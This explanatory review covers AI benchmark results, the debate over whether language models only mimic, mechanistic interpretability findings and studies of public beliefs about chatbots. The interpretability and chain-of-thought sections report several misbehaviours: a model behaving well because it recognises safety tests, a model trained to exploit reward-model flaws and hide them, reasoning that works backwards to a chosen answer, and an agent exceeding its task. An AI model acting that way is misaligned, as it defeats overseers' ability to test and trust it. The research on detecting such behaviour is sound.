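ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best AI score at their release in March 2026 was 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's model from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's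 context. The first score is better for comparing models. The 37-point gap comes from software around the model, so the higher score measures a whole system and is weaker evidence of what the weights can do.

Something similar has happened in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and reduced the set from 50 to 43. Its corrections affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so an answer is sometimes marked wrong because of an error in the test.

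These results make it much harder to argue that models can only repeat what they have read. The usual objection is that developers train their models on similar tasks. This is reasonable, since a company can generate any number of grid puzzles and reward a model for solving them. But a model that practises this way and then solves puzzles with new rules has learned something more general than a list of answers. The results don't show whether it would also do well on a kind of problem it hasn't practised, which careful sceptics doubt.

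With the standard harness, Astra still missed more than a third of the available score on games that people can solve. Millière and Buckner (2026) still find that small changes to the wording or structure of a task can make a model's performance collapse. But the failures on the kiwi problem and the Tower of Hanoi can't count as current unless someone repeats those tests with current models.

Open mathematical problems avoid part of the objection about practice, because they have no published solution for a model to memorise. Gilestro cites a 2026 project in which Feng and colleagues tested a Google system on 700 open conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. It produced five apparently new solutions that mathematicians confirmed. Feng and colleagues also searched the system's reasoning for signs that it had taken a solution from something it had read. Five in 700 is a low rate,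 but a look-up table could not produce even one new and correct proof.

OpenAI made a much bigger claim on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to check them. Even when a result has a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. For now, the manuscripts are weaker evidence than the five confirmed solutions, although they could become much stronger.

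### Would any result change a sceptic's mind?

As models pass one test after another, some sceptics accept each result and still deny that it is evidence of intelligence. Gilestro argues that many of them could never change their minds. He asks them to imagine that models keep improving until they match human experts on new tasks of every kind, and to say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. Their answer must be a test that someone could run, that applies equally to people and animals, and that they set before the results come in.

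One of the people Gilestro criticises is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that language models can't be intelligent because intelligence requires working with meanings and they work only with the form of text. Gilestro objects that if every impressive answer counts as clever handling of form, nothing a model does could count as evidence that it works with more than form. He adds that Floridi's original article also cited failures at simple mathematics, and that Floridi's verdict stayed the same after models overcame many of them.

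Gilestro also accuses some sceptics of holding models to a different standard from people. He cites Loru and colleagues, who compared six models with non-experts at judging the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings matched those of experts 85 to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance, yet Loru and colleagues called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge. The models' training data may have included information about the expert ratings, which would be a good reason for doubt. Researchers could test that specific objection by using new sources that nobody has rated.

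Gilestro doesn't accuse every sceptic of this. He accepts that someone can reasonably doubt whether a model's words connect to the world, or whether it has goals of its own, if they say what evidence would bear on the question. He also accepts specific worries about training data. But he rejects the blanket reply that everything a model does must come from its training data, because people learn from what they read too.

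The argument is right about some public uses of "it's just a parrot", but Gilestro inconsistently lists the parrot claim among those that no evidence could refute and then presents evidence that he thinks makes it very hard to defend. The most likely explanation is Manheim's, that the phrase covers several claims and only some of them are about behaviour. A philosopher who says that meaning requires a body may be making a claim about what "meaning" is rather than avoiding the evidence, though that claim can't be used to predict which problems a model will solve.

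The same question applies to people who think that models do reason or understand. They can explain away any failure as a bad prompt, an output limit, an old model or the way software splits words into tokens. Gilestro attributes models' famous failure to count the r's in "strawberry" partly to tokens, and compares it to the limits of human mental arithmetic. He is probably right, but someone who always has such an explanation is as hard to refute as the sceptics he criticises. He suggests that researchers should now ask which failures would justify a lower opinion of the models, but he doesn't name any.

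His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments. By this definition, a system with that capacity is intelligent whatever happens inside it. Like Floridi's, the definition settles in advance what kind of evidence matters, but it has the advantage that a model could fail to meet it.

Both sides can make claims that are easier to test. Lawsen claimed that models understood the Tower of Hanoi but didn't write out the long answers. This was a good claim because it implied that models would succeed if asked for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this, and the model they tested still failed. Someone who thinks models reason could also predict that irrelevant remarks will mislead a new model no more often than they mislead people. A sceptic could predict that a model will fail on a specific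 type of problem that is missing from its training data.

Testing the second prediction requires knowing what the training data contain. For fully open models such as K2, outsiders can search the data for similar problems, or train a small model on text without them. Only OpenAI can say what Astra was trained on, so outsiders can't tell how much of its score on the ARC games comes from training on similar games.

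## How much do specialists understand of what happens inside models?

Developers can record every number that a model computes while it writes a reply, but they usually can't say what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. It grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025, according to Wiblin, who interviewed one of its founders, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This research can settle some questions that behavioural tests can't, because two models may produce the same answers in different ways.

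### Reading, tracing and altering

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read them with a probe, a small program they train to guess some fact from the activations alone, such as whether the text is in French. If the probe guesses well on new texts, the activations must contain information about the language.

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't mean the model uses it. Someone could tell from the warmth of a car's bonnet that the engine has been running, but warming the bonnet won't start the car. To learn whether certain activations affect the reply, researchers have to alter them, for which they can switch them off, turn them up or down, or replace them with activations from another prompt.

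In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues replaced some of a model's activations to study how it does arithmetic. They ran the model on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", but gave one component the activations it had produced for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component contributed to the answer.

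Altering a model gives stronger evidence than finding a correlation, for the same reason that a drug trial gives stronger evidence than a survey of people who chose to take the drug. Researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone, so any difference in the reply must come from that change. Large alterations can still mislead, because they may put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. In the most convincing experiments, researchers therefore predict what the model will write after the alteration, which is harder than predicting that it will do worse.

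Researchers can also trace how one piece of internal activity leads to another. This is harder because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, since a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers get around this by training a second network to separate the activations into "features", patterns that often go with one recognisable concept. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, its model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

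### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers understand a few small networks almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. The network's clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 plus 50 is 150 minus 113, or 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 50 comes after 49.

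The trained network treats each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. To add two numbers, it combines the two turns into one. It does this with sines and cosines, using a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score. With a single hand, the score would be

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \quad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

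where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far the hand turns for each hour. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. This happens when $c$ equals $a+b$, or $a+b-113$ if the sum is too big for the clock, so the right answer gets the highest score.

With only one hand, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. If $k$ is 14, each hour turns the hand by about 45 degrees, and eight hours bring it almost back to where it started, so an answer that is 8 too high scores nearly as much as the right one. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five hands that turn at different speeds, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the effect for 100 + 50. It gives the five hands equal weight, which is only roughly what the network does.

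| Possible answer | Score with k = 14 alone | Score with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does, so the right answer now wins easily.

Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in the weights and then tested it by altering the network. When they removed the five speeds the network relied on, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced the network's scores with scores from the formula, and its loss on pairs it hadn't trained on fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so whatever the formula leaves out was apparently making the network a little worse.

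Early in training, the network got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as a look-up table would. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it got nearly all the others right too. Nanda and colleagues found that the clock method had been developing gradually while the memorised answers were still there. The sudden improvement came when training, which also penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore begin as something like a look-up table and end up with a general procedure.

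*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a network that produces its answer as an image. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn a different method. Knowing the task therefore isn't enough to tell which method a network has learned. Size is a bigger obstacle. Judging by its published dimensions, the clock network has a little over 200,000 weights, and it does one job. The flagship K2 model has more than a million times as many weights.

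### A board that nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained to continue sequences also learns about what those sequences describe. They used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board.

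The trained model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A powerful probe might compute the board from the list of moves by itself, but the high error rate on the random network suggests that this kind couldn't.

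The strongest evidence came from altering the model's activations. Li and colleagues changed them until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the model continue. If the model used this internal board to choose moves, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had made no difference. The model did just as well on altered boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Its training games included no such boards, so it can't have learned the right moves for them from examples.

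Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a complicated ("nonlinear") way, because simpler probes did badly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Nanda and others later found a closely related linear representation. So when a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the researchers didn't look for.

### Inside a commercial model

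Othello-GPT handles only 60 tokens and a board of 64 squares. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a much harder case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. They trained a partial replacement for the model, made up of 30 million features, and used it to diagram how features affected one another in producing an answer. The replacement doesn't match the original exactly, so they treated each diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by altering the original model.

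One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state on the way to the answer. The diagram also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association also contributed to the answer.

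The model could also choose a rhyme in advance. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some.

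To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The estimate narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the schoolbook method. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

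The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no obvious sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The use of the same feature here suggests that the model had not merely memorised written sums.

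Tracing also suggests why chatbots invent references. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. In one case, a researcher's name seems to have been familiar enough to suppress these features, so the model named a paper although it lacked the information to answer.

### Rules of thumb and a nonsensical law of gravity

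Nikankin and colleagues concluded that four open models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. For 226 − 68, they found a neuron that slightly raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons followed other simple rules, and 158 scored highest because several of these rules each raised its score a little. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get sums right.

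The two studies of arithmetic agree more than this suggests. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the routes they found as heuristics, and the other study's neuron for answers between 150 and 180 resembles their route that estimated an answer near 92. With enough such rules, a model can get every sum in a certain range right, as an algorithm would. But a rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with numbers in the millions, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any length. This fits the careful sceptic's view that models do well near their training examples and badly far from them.

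But Nikankin and colleagues studied small numbers (up to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B), and their models had to answer immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought may follow the schoolbook method in its written steps, even if it uses rules of thumb to compute each one.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a clearer case of a model that predicts well without finding the law behind its data. Its researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets until it predicted their paths accurately. Under Newton's law, the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ falls with the square of the distance $r$ between them:

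$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The researchers reasoned that if the model had found this law, it would tend to follow it when it generalised from a small amount of new data about forces. But the formula that best fitted the model's predicted forces made no physical sense.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likens the difference to that between Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, and Newton, who explained it. It also reports that the failure persisted in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens. Chatbots are trained on textbooks that state Newton's law, so they may do better than a model trained only on orbits. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer from a model's accurate predictions that it represents the world correctly. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is stronger because Li and colleagues looked for that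 representation inside the model and altered it.

### Words the model doesn't write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported a way to list the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Their method measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, and therefore the words it writes now or later:

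$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ for those at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts to learn what an activation tends to make the model write in general rather than in one particular text. The method then gives a ranked list of words for each layer when applied to a new prompt.

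Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the lists of its internal representations included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. The researchers then suppressed this whole set of representations. The model could still write fluently and understand what it read, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down.

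They compare these representations to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory's term for the small part of the brain's activity that people can report and reason with. They don't claim that the model works as a brain does, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. The method mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and its lists make little sense for roughly the first third of the layers.

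Anthropic was studying its own model, so outside checks are valuable. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### What remains of the pattern-matcher?

Critics who call language models pattern-matchers usually mean that the models reproduce regularities of their training text without general procedures or a model of what the text is about. The altered board in Othello-GPT is enough to refute the claim that models of that kind do nothing else, and swapping Texas for California is evidence against the same claim about a commercial model. But these cases don't show that models generally work by sound procedures, and the rules of thumb for arithmetic and the nonsensical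 force law are evidence that they don't.

A single answer can involve both reasoning and memorisation. The model found Austin through Texas and also through a direct association with Dallas, and it added two numbers partly by using a memorised table for single digits. People do this too, since few work out 6 + 9 from first principles.

Nobody knows how much of a model's work consists of general procedures, and the published examples probably make models look tidier than they are. Researchers write about the cases they understand, and they are more likely to recognise a neat mechanism than many overlapping rules of thumb. Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples a biased sample.

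Every mechanism described here matches patterns of some kind if "pattern" includes the rule that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and some defenders of the phrase might make this argument. But "pattern" then also includes carrying the 1, so the phrase no longer distinguishes a model from a schoolchild or helps predict which problems either will get wrong.

### Is it true that nobody understands them?

Amodei's essay is one of the best-known sources for the idea that nobody understands AI. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." A footnote limits the claim to the mechanisms models learn, as opposed to how models are built. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* is also more careful, saying that models' developers don't understand how models do "most of the things they do."

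Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, what they learned covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their tools also treated where the model directs its attention as given, so they couldn't explain that part of the computation. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the share found was about 3% or less.

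Amodei was nonetheless optimistic. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems", and he said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the research, which Amodei acknowledged in the essay.

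A few weeks later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, that the whole approach is probably a mistake. Their main argument resembles the one Lillicrap and Kording made in 2019, that nobody should expect a short description of such a large network. They add that a summary would have to leave out rare cases, and the dangers often lie in those cases. They think AI researchers should study patterns across many neurons rather than individual parts, just as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule.

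They also list methods that disappointed. One produced pictures that supposedly showed which parts of an image a network was using, but the pictures hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In another, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear theme until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that did one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

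These are good reasons to distrust a simple explanation of what a neuron does, especially if nobody has tested it by altering the model. The argument about size is less convincing against Amodei's actual goal, because a developer might detect a dangerous tendency without fully understanding the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without fully understanding the body. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept something similar, since the method they prefer also reads and alters activations. They have used that method in their own research, so they aren't neutral either.

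In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", though not impossible. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. It had expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It now prefers to choose a practical problem and measure whether its methods help. Nanda, who leads the team, also led the earlier work on the 113-hour clock, so he knows what a complete explanation looks like.

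The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) shows how useful a partial explanation can be. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model was often recognising the tests and behaving well because of that. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that went with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda points out that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

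The public statements that followed in September 2026 need careful reading. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI. He was referring to AI's effects on the world, and his statement would be true even if researchers could explain every weight. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated to Axios the idea that developers are "sort of growing" their models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, wrote that checking models for hidden problems "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. His remark suggests that Anthropic was still some way from its 2027 goal.

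Specialists might explain many parts of a model correctly and still not understand the whole. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. They recommend methods from the life sciences, in which researchers coordinate their work to find out how the parts are organised. Biologists understand a great deal about cells and organs, but that took a long time, and AI systems, unlike organisms, are replaced every few months.

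### Does a chain of thought show what the model did?

Reading a model's own account of its reasoning is much easier than tracing 30 million features, but such accounts are informative without being reliable. A model that wrongly reports carrying the 1 isn't necessarily hiding anything. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to do sums in a separate process, so nothing made its explanations match its method.

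Unlike an explanation given after the answer, a chain of thought comes first and can affect the answer, but the model may have settled on a result before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. To a reader, the chain of thought would have looked like a calculation that reached the answer independently.

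Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its answers. In an earlier experiment that Lindsey and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores its responses, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. They also penalised it for mentioning these flaws, and it then didn't mention them when asked. Yet a feature for the flaws was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of 100 when the same text wasn't formatted as a chat.

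On the other hand, chains of thought can be surprisingly explicit about misconduct. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators found one in which an OpenAI agent acknowledged that it was going beyond its task. A chain of thought that describes misconduct is therefore a good reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking one doesn't rule misconduct out. To check, researchers need independent evidence of what the model computed, which they can get only for some prompts and with considerable effort.

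Whether it is fair to say that nobody understands AI models therefore depends on what there is to understand.

| | What specialists know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe | How to build, train and run a model, although companies keep many details secret | Exactly which abilities and habits a training run will produce |
| Single mechanisms | Nearly everything about a few small networks, and the main steps behind some replies from commercial models | How typical these examples are, and how models produce most other replies |
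| Whole models | Some general facts, such as that several routes often contribute to one answer | How all the parts work together, and how to rule out dangerous behaviour |

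## Does explaining the mechanism change what people believe and do?

Weizenbaum expected a program to lose its magic once someone explained how it worked. Researchers have begun to test whether a short explanation of chatbots changes what people believe about them and how much people rely on them.

### Five minutes of explanation

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of computing or AI to watch one of three videos or none (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, a similar introduction and a section on how LLMs learn from large amounts of text.

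One video presented LLMs as machines and explained next-word prediction and why the same prompt can get different replies. Another presented them as tools, with examples of tasks and tips on writing prompts. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to an LLM with talking to a close friend who cares about you.

Participants then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The table gives the main differences between the groups, all on scales from 1 to 7.

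| What participants rated | Higher average | Lower average |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 mental capacities | Companion video, 2.76 | Everyone else, 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | Companion video, 5.00 | Everyone else, 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | Companion video, 2.15 | Everyone else, 1.62 |
| Trust in what LLMs write | Tool video, 4.77 | Companion video, 4.31 |
| Confidence in getting LLMs to do what they want | Tool video, 5.39; machine video, 5.15 | No video, 4.70 |
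| Feelings about LLMs (higher is more positive) | Machine video, 4.98 | No video, 4.48 |
| Confidence in their ratings of mental capacities | Any video, 4.95 | No video, 4.47 |

The companion video raised people's ratings even for capacities it hadn't mentioned, but the machine video, which explained the mechanism, didn't lower them. This may be partly because some of the ratings had little room to fall, since hardly anyone thinks that a chatbot gets tired even without any explanation.

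Ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen much further, but these capacities included doing computations and remembering things, which someone who understands the mechanism might still attribute to an LLM. Practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey were more willing than the public to say AI can think, so there is no reason to assume that learning about the mechanism should lower such ratings.

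The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it doesn't show that people had learned something true. People who watched a video were more confident in their ratings on average, and this group included people who had just heard that LLMs are "social and intelligent beings". Elsayed and Verheyen's students likewise rated their understanding of ChatGPT higher after reading a warning that didn't explain how ChatGPT works.

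In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions, reading a reply from a fictitious chatbot called Theta before each answer. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some of the right ones and some of the wrong ones. In one reply, Theta wrote that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, that the government has completely banned diving there, and that tour companies take divers to see it.

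The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was about 75% of the time in every group. But people who watched the machine video agreed with 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the self-contradictory ones. For people who watched no video, the published estimates imply about 84% and 65%. The machine video therefore seems to have reduced agreement with self-contradictory replies by about 8 percentage points.

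This effect is useful, but it didn't necessarily make people more accurate. Half of the self-contradictory replies reached the right answer, so rejecting all of them would not have improved accuracy. Across all the groups, participants were right about 45% of the time whether or not Theta contradicted itself, which is slightly worse than guessing, probably because many of the questions had surprising answers. They also agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones.

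Chen and colleagues found the effect in a comparison they had registered in advance, so it is less likely to be a fluke. But Theta contradicted itself far more often than a real chatbot would, and participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. They also answered soon after watching the video, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

Using Theta also affected beliefs. People who had watched the companion video rated LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if asked before the questions and 5.41 if asked afterwards. Ratings from people who had watched the tool video were also lower after the questions. A few minutes with an unreliable chatbot may therefore correct an inflated view of it, though ordinary users rarely see so many contradictions in a row.

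### Does knowing more make AI less appealing?

If explaining AI makes it seem less magical, people who know more about it might be less keen to use it. Most people expect them to be keener. In 2025, Tully, Longoni and Appel asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*).

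Tully and colleagues ran seven studies, and in most of them people who knew less were more willing to use AI. The first compared 27 countries, using an index of AI-related jobs, skills and courses. The others tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

In one study, 234 undergraduates read a report written by ChatGPT and rated how much they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work as written). Each additional correct answer on a 25-question test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would be about half a point less willing to use the tool than one with 10.

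Tully and colleagues argue that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. This fills them with awe, they say, which makes them want to use it. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, those with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical." In another study, people with lower scores were slightly more willing to adopt AI, even though they thought it was less capable and feared its effects on humanity more.

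In the last study, one group of participants said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to make the main decision in tasks that call for human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. Another group rated tasks in the same fields that don't require those qualities, such as checking facts. Each extra right answer on a 17-question test was associated with a 0.12-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale for the first kind of task, and a 0.08-point higher preference for the second. People who knew more therefore distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task, rather than being against AI in general.

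The results also depend on what counts as using AI. In their third study, Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and averaged their answers. In June 2026, Inouzhe Valdes reanalysed the data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, separating writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four: image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps.

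The table compares people whose test scores differ by one standard deviation, about 2.3 questions. A figure of 1 would mean no difference, and 0.69 means the person with the higher score had 31% lower odds of reporting more frequent use.

| What the analysis controlled for | Writing assistants | The other four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy | 0.91 (not significant) | 0.69 (significant) |
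| Tully and colleagues' original choices, which include readiness to adopt technology but not age or income | 0.75 (significant) | 0.61 (significant) |

The link is clear for the other tools, but for writing assistants it depends on what the analysis controls for. Inouzhe Valdes doesn't claim that there is no link for writing assistants. For the other tools, the difference was mostly in whether people had tried them, rather than how often they used them. The evidence that people with lower scores had tried a wider range of AI products is therefore stronger than the evidence that they used chatbots more.

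Careless answers might also explain part of the pattern. People who click at random will do badly on the test and spread their other answers across the scale. For each of the four tools other than writing assistants, between 65 and 78% of participants answered "Never", so random clicking would look like unusually heavy use. Answers about writing assistants were already spread out, so random clicking would affect them less. Tully and colleagues checked for inattention at the start of this study, which removed only four people. In their study of undergraduates, 42% failed a check near the end, although the result remained significant without them.

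Even if the link is real, teaching people about AI might not make them less willing to use it, because people with different test scores also differ in other ways. In the third study, those who knew more about AI also tended to know more about history, biology, geography and literature. Researchers can control for the differences they measure, but they may not measure all the relevant ones. Someone's job, friends or earlier bad experience with AI could affect both how much they know about it and whether they use it.

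Tully and colleagues' evidence for the role of magic comes from mediation analysis, which splits a link into two parts:

$$c = c' + a \times b$$

Here $c$ is the total change in willingness to use AI for each extra right answer. $a$ is the change in how magical AI seems for each extra right answer, and $b$ is the change in willingness for each extra point on the magic rating, among people with the same test score. The product $a \times b$ is the part of $c$ accounted for by how magical AI seems, and $c'$ is the rest.

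In the sample that resembled the US population, the total link ($c$) was −0.10, and the part explained by magic ($a \times b$) was estimated at between −0.03 and −0.01, or only about a tenth to a third of the total. In the later study that also measured awe, the total link was smaller, and magic and awe together accounted for at least half of it.

The statistical analysis can't show whether people want to use AI because it seems magical, or are more inclined to call it magical because they already enjoy using it. Varying the tasks in the last study helps show when the link appears, but the researchers didn't change what anyone knew. Tully and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on how teaching people about AI affects their willingness to use it.

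Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing this because it randomly assigned who saw an explanation. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs, and more confident that they could use them, than those who watched no video. This is some evidence against the idea that a short explanation puts people off. It isn't decisive, since feeling positive about LLMs is different from using them, and a five-minute video is much less than a course. The video's introduction also presented LLMs as popular and important, which may have contributed to the results.

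### Changing only the words

Some critics think the language people use about AI misleads the public even when nobody makes a false claim. The word "hallucination", for example, may suggest that a chatbot has experiences. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms, changes readers' opinions.

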